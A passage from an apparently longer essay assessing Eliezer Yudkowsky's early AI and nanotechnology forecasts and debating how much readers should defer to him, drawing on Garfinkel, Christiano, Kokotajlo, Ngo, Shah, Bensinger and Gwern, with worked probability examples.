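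Yudkowsky's later forecasts are better evidence of whether he changed. Bensinger suspected that in 2010 or 2014, Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive later than most effective altruists who worried about it expected. He recalled that Yudkowsky had thought computers would take longer to master Go than the researcher Carl Shulman thought they would, and that the institute used to say the risk from AI was high, but not because AGI was imminent. These are a colleague's recollections, but if they are right, Yudkowsky did not have a lasting habit of giving early dates.

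In the 2021 essay, Yudkowsky declined to name a year and acknowledged only that his behaviour seemed to imply a median "well before 2050". In *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander (2022) found few numbers from him beyond the 50-50 odds on 2030 that he had offered Caplan "not totally seriously". This caution may show that he learned from his early misses, but it also leaves outsiders with few forecasts to score.

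Yudkowsky does not seem to have answered Garfinkel himself. Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky had not had time to review the post before it appeared.

### Cherry-picking

Garfinkel had told readers that his examples were cherry-picked. One commenter explained why it is still hard to know what to conclude from them, using an imaginary woman called Alice who has a reputation for being extremely moral. Someone hires an investigator to find as many of her misdeeds as possible, and publishes the list. Readers already assumed that Alice had done some things wrong, so if the list is milder than they expected from a determined investigator, they should think better of her than before. To judge the list, they need to know how hard the investigator looked, how much wrongdoing they would have expected, and how much good Alice has done.

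Bad misses can be much weaker evidence of overconfidence when a critic has searched for them, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be overconfident or sound. An ordinary look at the record would turn up two bad misses with probability 0.6 if the forecaster is overconfident and 0.2 if sound. Finding them raises the reader's belief in overconfidence from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. If a critic instead searched the whole record for misses, so that the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.8, the same two misses raise the reader's belief only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8), or about 54%.

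The number of predictions the critic could choose from also matters. Suppose sound forecasters get one dramatic prediction in ten badly wrong, overconfident ones get four in ten badly wrong, and the errors are independent. A sound forecaster who makes thirty predictions has an 82% chance of at least two bad misses, so finding two is very weak evidence of overconfidence. With only three predictions, the chance is under 3% for a sound forecaster and 35% for an overconfident one, so two misses would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

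Garfinkel's original impression concerned the beliefs that had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. Few people have more than three or four such beliefs, so his examples would count for a lot if they were the full list, but he gave up the claim that they were. The two clear misses are also weaker evidence than two unrelated errors would be. Yudkowsky formed both expectations in the same few years, and he wanted to build AI quickly because he expected nanotechnology soon.

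Garfinkel thought it was fair to choose one-sided examples when someone is already highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes. This is reasonable for readers who have heard only praise, but it does not help readers who have no opinion of Yudkowsky yet. Another commenter suggested that anyone who thought Yudkowsky was wrong about everything should find it notable that Garfinkel had to go back at least fifteen years for good examples. The reply was that this depends on how many checkable predictions Yudkowsky has made since then.

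One commenter proposed a later example, Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics was "an obvious fact" for anyone who understood the relevant ideas. On this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. The commenter said that Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert sympathetic to both Yudkowsky and many-worlds, considered Yudkowsky too confident. A former professional physicist in the discussion thought the confidence was justified.

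Christiano replied that the many-worlds example did not belong in a track record, because nothing had happened since 2008 to settle the question. He agreed, however, that Yudkowsky was wrong to compare the case for many-worlds with the case for the Earth going round the Sun. The objection that Yudkowsky was too young does not apply to this example, because he was 28 or 29 at the time. But like Garfinkel's disputed examples, it persuades only people who already think he was overconfident about the subject.

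### Survival

If nanotechnology had killed everyone by 2010, nobody would be alive to check Yudkowsky's forecast. One commenter concluded from this that readers should not count humanity's survival against him, and should judge only whether his reasons were bad.

Another commenter answered with a thought experiment. Terrorists have tied up a prisoner and his friend Eli in a room with a device the prisoner cannot see clearly. Eli is 99% sure that it is a bomb and that each minute it has a 50% chance of exploding and killing them both. Twelve hours later, nothing has happened, and Eli says he is pretty sure there is a bomb in the light fixture too. The commenter asked whether the prisoner should believe him.

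By the ordinary rules of probability, the prisoner should lose most of his trust in Eli. Even if he started out as sure as Eli, his credence in the first bomb should fall from 99% to about 9% after ten minutes of silence, and to almost zero after twelve hours. The first commenter accepted this and wrote "oops", but was still uneasy. Eli could never have won a bet on the bomb, because he would be dead if he were right. If people can only lose by making such forecasts, they have a reason to keep sincere fears to themselves. That is a good argument about how to treat people who raise alarms, but it doesn't settle whether the prisoner should worry about the light fixture.

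A third commenter was willing to say that the prisoner learned nothing from surviving. The reply described a tour of a factory that makes real bombs and perfect replicas on alternate days. Eli drops the latest product on its ignition button, and nothing happens. A real bomb would have killed everybody unless it were a one-in-a-million dud, so someone who began with even odds should now favour a replica day by about a million to one. Anyone who rejects those odds has to hold that people learn nothing from an outcome if they could not have lived to see the alternative.

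Even someone who holds this view should count the nanotechnology forecast as a miss, because Yudkowsky gave humanity some chance of survival. Suppose, for illustration, that he put an 80% chance on nanotechnology by 2010 and a 30% chance on surviving it, while a sceptic put the chance of nanotechnology at 5%. By Yudkowsky's numbers, 45% of the futures with survivors have no nanotechnology, compared with 98% by the sceptic's. The absence of nanotechnology then favours the sceptic by about two to one. It would favour the sceptic by nearly five to one if survival counted as evidence in the ordinary way, so the objection weakens the evidence considerably but does not remove it.

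Yudkowsky's missed AI dates can't be excused on the grounds that nobody would survive to credit a correct forecast. In 1999 he expected a seed AI to rescue humanity, so if he had been right, people would have been alive to give him credit.

### Whether 2020 was nearly right

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, argued in 2023 that Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate of 2020 for a seed AI, one of the supposed failures, was a good prediction. He thought AGI would probably arrive in the 2020s, most likely between 2025 and 2030. He reasoned that if Yudkowsky's median was 2020, he probably put about 30% on the 2020s and perhaps 15% on 2025 to 2030. Kokotajlo thought almost everyone else in 1999 would have put 0% on those later years, and the more sensible people perhaps 1%.

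If AGI arrives between 2025 and 2030, Yudkowsky's advantage over a sceptic who gave it 1% would be 15 to 1 on these figures. A reader who had trusted the two equally would then give Yudkowsky about 94% of that trust. But the probabilities are Kokotajlo's, and Yudkowsky gave only a "most realistic" date and an earliest one. Less than two years later he gave a range that ended in 2020 and dismissed 2025 as ridiculously late, which suggests he put very little probability on later years. If he had put 2% on 2025 to 2030, his advantage would be only 2 to 1.

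The result also depends on whom Yudkowsky is compared with. If Vinge's forecast is spread evenly over the 25 years from 2005 to 2030, it puts nearly a fifth of its probability on the last five years, more than Kokotajlo assigns to Yudkowsky's forecast for that period. Yudkowsky's forecast of 2020 looks impressive next to people who had never considered the question, but not next to Vinge, from whom he took the idea.

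It was also not unusual to expect AI in about twenty years. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found evidence for the popular belief that people always predict AI is 15 to 25 years away, but not for another, that people predict it will arrive just before their own deaths. A 1999 forecast of 2020 looks 21 years ahead, which is within that range. They also found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions. If people predict AI in about twenty years in every decade, some of them will eventually be right without special knowledge.

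Kokotajlo was also selective. The sentence that gives the 2020 date also contains the failed forecast of nanowar. If Yudkowsky had put 70% on nanowar before 2015 and the sceptic 2%, its absence would cut Yudkowsky's credit from 15:1 to about 5:1, at least for people who count survival as evidence. By early 2001, Yudkowsky had also moved his best guess for AI to 2008. Judging him by the 2020 date alone is the same kind of cherry-picking that Kokotajlo's side objected to in Garfinkel, but in Yudkowsky's favour.

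By December 2026 no seed AI had surpassed humans. On Kokotajlo's figures, Yudkowsky had put about 70% of his probability on years that had passed by then, so the 1% sceptic had given more than three times as much probability to this outcome. The final score could still be very different, because many forecasters now expect AGI much sooner than they used to. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, and that the discussion now ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He attributed later dates to people who expect the current approach to AI to fail.

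If AGI comes in the late 2020s, it will fall in the window Kokotajlo had in mind, and Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate will have been less than ten years too early. If it comes around 2040, he will have been wrong by twenty years. Kokotajlo's figures leave him only about 20% for the years after 2030, so a sceptic who gave those years 95% would have put nearly five times as much probability on that outcome.

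## What a track record should change in whom we trust

Even if the early dates show that Yudkowsky is overconfident, people may still have good reason to listen to him, because someone who estimates probabilities poorly can still have ideas that few others have. Much of the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* was about whether original ideas or accurate probabilities matter more when deciding whom to trust.

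### What pioneers deserve

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought it plainly wrong to give Yudkowsky no more weight than any other smart person who had studied the subject. He called Yudkowsky one of the few best thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic. He argued that people with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made big claims, often because they could not have produced the early insights themselves. In a new field, he argued, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thought that on such large questions people should defer to others mainly about which ideas to take seriously, and only secondarily to adopt their estimates.

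Kokotajlo compared Yudkowsky to the physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw the atomic bomb and its danger to humanity years before others did, but also predicted that the Nazis would win the war. He advised readers to move their credences towards Yudkowsky's without adopting his outright. They might conclude that "we're probably doomed", but not that the chance of doom is 99%.

Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative but denied that this makes Yudkowsky's probabilities better than those of other researchers, including Ngo. He gave the example of someone who warned in 2020 of a 50% chance of nuclear war within five years. Suppose most people put the chance at 1% then and raised it to 5% when Russia invaded Ukraine. The person who gave the warning may well have noticed something the others had missed, but the others' increase to 5% does not show that 50% was ever reasonable.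 The five years have since passed without such a war, which favours an estimate of 5% over one of 50% by nearly two to one.

Ngo's argument explains why a pioneer's record will contain misses, but readers can't use it to decide how far to trust the pioneer's next estimate, because a miss may come from the difficulty of the subject or from the haste that made the person early. Garfinkel added that pioneers can become attached to their theories, while people who are persuaded later have at least shown they can change their minds. He gave the example of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who publicly dismissed AI risk, later took it seriously and then wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong. Garfinkel saw no reason to defer more to Yudkowsky's risk estimates than to Karnofsky's.

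### Whether the field's agreement counts

Garfinkel had cited a survey in which AI safety researchers gave less weight to Yudkowsky's kind of catastrophe than they had when they entered the field. Gwern replied that the organizations employing those researchers would not exist without Yudkowsky, who had been almost alone in the 1990s. He argued that anyone who counts the researchers' small shift away from Yudkowsky against him must also count the much larger shift towards him that brought them into the field. Gwern used Karnofsky's story to support this. Karnofsky encountered these ideas in 2007 and did not think they justified a donation. He assumed that experts had good counterarguments, then moved to San Francisco and found that they had hardly thought about the question. Open Philanthropy later gave millions of dollars to Yudkowsky's institute and similar groups.

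One commenter answered that a forecaster's record should consist mainly of claims that events have settled. Many clever people now think AI risk is serious, but their agreement doesn't settle the question, and no event has yet shown that they are right. The same commenter pointed out that someone biased towards doom will spend more time looking for neglected dangers, and so is more likely to find a real one. Yudkowsky's success in drawing attention to AI is therefore compatible with the bias that Garfinkel suspected.

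The field's agreement is also weaker evidence if people reached it by deferring to Yudkowsky. A commenter suggested counting Nate Soares, then the head of Yudkowsky's institute, as a second very capable person with similar views and a similar estimate of doom. Another replied that nobody was likely to get that job without agreeing. Karnofsky's agreement is better evidence, because he started out unconvinced and looked for objections. But the view he came to accept was that the risk deserved serious work. Garfinkel observed that few people in the movement still disputed this, and that the open question was whether the chance of catastrophe was nearer 5% or 99%.

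Christiano's agreement with Yudkowsky is similar evidence, since he has also disagreed with him on many key issues. In June 2022 Christiano published a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. Garfinkel thought the list was more useful than his own post. Ngo called the agreements a significant testament to Yudkowsky's track record and expected many other alignment researchers to share them. Agreement from a critic is stronger evidence than agreement from a colleague, but it still isn't a prediction that events have shown to be right or wrong.

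Not all the ideas started with Yudkowsky, either. Gwern described Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence* (2014) as Yudkowsky "with the serial numbers filed off". Another commenter credited Bostrom with the point that intelligence does not guarantee morality, which Bostrom had made to Yudkowsky in a 1998 mailing-list thread. Bostrom also argued in that thread that the 150,000 people who die each day must be weighed against everyone who might live in the future, an early form of his later argument that safety matters more than speed. Yudkowsky, too, wrote there that the chance of success mattered more than a delay of centuries. *Superintelligence* did borrow from Yudkowsky, since its chapter on takeoff uses terms from his 2008 debate with Hanson. Gwern's argument therefore supports giving Yudkowsky a good deal of the credit, but not all of it.

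### Ngo and Shah on what a discount would change

Ngo also doubted that the size of the discount matters much in practice. If Yudkowsky's credences on his biggest claims were twice as high as they should be, he would score terribly as a forecaster. But Ngo argued that a grantmaker in a field as uncertain as AI alignment would seldom reverse a decision because an estimate of a project's value was off by a factor of two.

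One commenter objected that in nuclear policy every strategy might prevent a war or cause a worse one. If a strategy has three units of expected benefit and two of expected harm, halving the benefit makes it a bad idea. Ngo answered that in alignment, at least, people trying to do good should avoid options whose expected benefits and harms are so close.

Shah thought the differences were usually far greater than twofold. He had heard that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%. At that figure, work to stop a pandemic from ending humanity keeps only 1/10,000 of its long-term value, while at 50% it keeps half. Even at 95%, the work would be worth a tenth of what it is worth at 50%. Shah also guessed that Yudkowsky would give a typical set of alignment papers less than a 1% chance of helping a newcomer become an effective researcher, while Shah himself would give them more than 50%.

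Ngo replied that neither he nor Garfinkel wanted anyone to adopt Yudkowsky's literal credences. He worked through another of Shah's examples, an organization that would help Yudkowsky himself get more done. Its value, Ngo said, depends mainly on whether a few key claims behind Yudkowsky's research are right. Say that Yudkowsky gives those claims 90% and Ngo gives them 10%. Someone choosing between the two men outright would face a ninefold difference. But the actual proposal was to halve Yudkowsky's 90% to correct for overconfidence and then give the result 30% of the weight, with the other 70% going to researchers who, for simplicity, all agree with Ngo:

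0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

Ngo compared this with 0.1, the figure for a reader who gives Yudkowsky no special weight. The organization looks about twice as valuable, which Ngo considered a small difference.

Shah called this a "crazy way to do cost-effectiveness analyses". By the same method, if supporters of deworming children gave their case a 70% chance of being right and a critic gave it 50%, the supporters could never value deworming at more than 1.4 times what the critic did. The ratio of the two sides' probabilities equals the ratio of the values they put on a project only if they agree on how much good it would do if the claims behind it were true. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about that too.

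Both men's numbers depend on how a reader combines the views. If 30% of the weight goes to a 99.99% chance of doom and 70% to a 50% chance, the average chance of surviving AI is about 35%. Pandemic work then keeps 35% of its value instead of 50%, and Shah's factor of 10,000 disappears. But an extremely high estimate still raises the average a lot. If one view with 30% of the weight values a project at 1,000 times what everyone else does, the average is about 300 times their value. So Ngo's twofold result doesn't hold in general, and Shah's enormous factors apply mostly to people who adopt Yudkowsky's view entirely.

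### Borrowing advice instead of probabilities

Shah and Ngo diverged because Shah began by comparing actions using probabilities borrowed from others, while Ngo wanted to derive a plan of action from each worldview (someone's whole way of understanding a subject) before combining them. Ngo set out this idea in full in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (July 2022).

Ngo illustrates the trouble with averaging beliefs by imagining a student deciding whether to apply to MIT. One adviser says the student will very likely get in and very likely regret going. Another says the student has almost no chance of getting in but would be very happy there. If the first adviser puts admission at 90% and happiness at 10%, and the second puts them at 10% and 90%, each implies a 9% chance of getting in and being happy. A student who averages the two questions separately gets 50% for each, or 25%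 for both, and applies with more optimism than either adviser would support.

Averaging only the final values would avoid this error, but different worldviews have no common unit of value, and one with astronomical stakes can outweigh all the others. Ngo instead proposes that the reader estimate how useful each worldview's advice is, work out which decisions matter most according to each, and build a compromise plan. He compares this to a parliament where delegates have votes in proportion to the reader's trust and give way on what they care about least. In his exchange with Shah, he suggested that under such a compromise Yudkowsky's worldview would get some of the time spent teaching promising new researchers, but would not redirect all the money for preventing pandemics.

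Shah accepted this as a reasonable way to defer, but thought the weights still mattered a lot. Cutting one person's weight from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the resources elsewhere. Raising it from 10% to 20% doubles the resources for that person's plans and the number of newcomers who train in their approach. Ngo answered that alignment researchers did not know how to use much more money, and that he preferred people to act on strong views of their own. His answer largely leaves out Shah's point about newcomers, who have to choose an approach to train in before they have such views.

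They also disagreed about how to set the weights. Both would ideally ask how well things would have gone if people had followed someone's past advice. Because that is hard to find out, they rated things that are easier to assess. The scores out of ten are rough personal judgments.

| What a reader could look at | Ease of judging it, according to Shah | How well it predicts future impact, according to Shah | How well it predicts future impact, according to Ngo |
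|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs and credences | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Whether beliefs pointed in the right direction | No score | No score | 3 |
| Coherence of the person's worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Likely results of following past advice | 1 | 7 | No score |

Shah rated coherence low because most people considered experts already have it. Ngo rated credences low partly because some people report what their own arguments imply, while others first adjust their estimates towards those of their colleagues. The second group looks better calibrated, but a reader who defers to them may only be hearing their colleagues' opinions again.

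Ngo's test does not clearly support Yudkowsky's early advice. Ngo argued that good advice often doesn't depend on the exact credence, because someone who expects nanotechnology within a decade would recommend working on it whether their credence was 50% or 90%. That holds for the choice of subject, but Yudkowsky's advice in 1999 was to hurry, and the case for hurrying depended on his dates. If nanotechnology was decades away, nobody needed to rush to build a seed AI before it arrived. In late 1998 he was also content to let such an AI choose its own morality, so by his own later standards his advice was dangerous. His later advice, to start alignment research early, looks much better. Ngo thought it was clearly good, and Shah agreed that it had probably done more good than harm, though he had met machine-learning researchers who dismissed the whole subject as "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky".

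### Deferring less to everyone

Bensinger thought the movement argued too much about whom to defer to and deferred too much overall. He wanted its members to defer a medium amount and build their own models far more. He wrote that Yudkowsky should get a fairly large slice of the "deference pie" but that the pie should shrink a lot. Yudkowsky's total influence could then fall even if his share rose. Someone who takes 80% of their view from others, and a quarter of that from Yudkowsky, gets 20% of their view from him. If they cut the 80% to 40% and raise his share to two fifths, they get 16% from him.

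Bensinger compared deference to trading in a stock market. Prices are informative because some investors do their own research, and they would become less accurate if everyone just trusted them. *Dangers of deference*, an essay from September 2022, adds that people who adopt someone else's opinion lack the detail that produced it, so they cannot act on it well or update it correctly when new evidence arrives. Someone who adopts a 95% chance of doom from Yudkowsky, for example, does not know which experimental result should lower it.

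Garfinkel, to whose reflections Bensinger was replying, had written that it is natural and rational for people new to a subject to defer. If he had ten hours to form a view about some use of nanotechnology, he would not spend them learning chemistry, and he would certainly want to know what people who had already studied the question believed. Even readers who evaluate arguments for themselves have to choose which arguments to read. One commenter said they would probably have skipped "AGI Ruin" if an unknown person had written it, and had read it carefully largely because of Yudkowsky's track record and writing ability. Bensinger's advice suits people who will spend years on AI, but a donor or a student with a free weekend still needs some idea of whose estimates to trust.

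### The argument since 2023

Critics continued to cite Garfinkel's post. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* linked to it in April 2023, and *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* that August. Critics again called Yudkowsky overconfident when he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%.

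Harms, who works on alignment at Yudkowsky's institute, answered the review at length. As he describes it, the reviewer complained that the book's arguments did not justify such extreme pessimism, whereas Garfinkel's complaint was about forecasts made in the 1990s. Harms called it an ad hominem to attack the book because its authors seem irrationally confident, since their confidence has no bearing on whether its thesis is true. But he agrees with Garfinkel on the practical point, because he also thought that a non-expert who finished this one short book as pessimistic as its authors would be making a mistake.

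Harms is right that a bad forecasting record cannot refute an argument. But he also attributes the authors' pessimism to their many years of looking for solutions and finding none, and he says the reviewer knows almost nothing of the experiences behind it. Readers cannot inspect those experiences either, so they must trust the authors' judgment of them, which makes a record of past judgments relevant.

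The reviewer's method shows how little protection readers get from doing the estimate themselves. Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the chances that things go wrong at five stages:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

The reviewer noted that a reader who gave each stage an 80% chance would get an overall probability of about one in three. Harms objected that people who divide a disaster into stages are tempted to overlook other routes to the same result and to give each stage a moderate probability, which makes almost anything look unlikely. The final figure depends on judgments about unprecedented events, and neither side has a scored record of such judgments.

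Technical experts may not be the right people to make those judgments. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society rest largely on assumptions about history and technological change. People disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether progress keeps accelerating or levels off. Fisher and Severini want a wider notion of expertise because knowing how today's systems work does not answer those questions. They cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who described himself as "mildly depressed" and attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament.

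The American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and wrote in 1909 that progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Yudkowsky's 1996 letter gave the same year. If human-level AI arrives before 2030, Adams will have come about as close as Yudkowsky's letter did, despite writing more than eighty years earlier, but that would not make him an authority on alignment. A nearly correct date is a reason to trust someone only if the reasoning behind it was also right.

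In 2022, Garfinkel preferred to rely instead on the average view of thoughtful people who had studied the problem. Suppose nine such people put the risk at 5% and Yudkowsky puts it at 95%. The average is 14%, and counting Yudkowsky twice raises it to 21%. If five of the nine move to 30%, the average reaches 26.5% with Yudkowsky counted only once. Readers who took Garfinkel's advice and give Yudkowsky no special weight therefore still have to keep track of what the other researchers think, and should become more worried when those researchers do.
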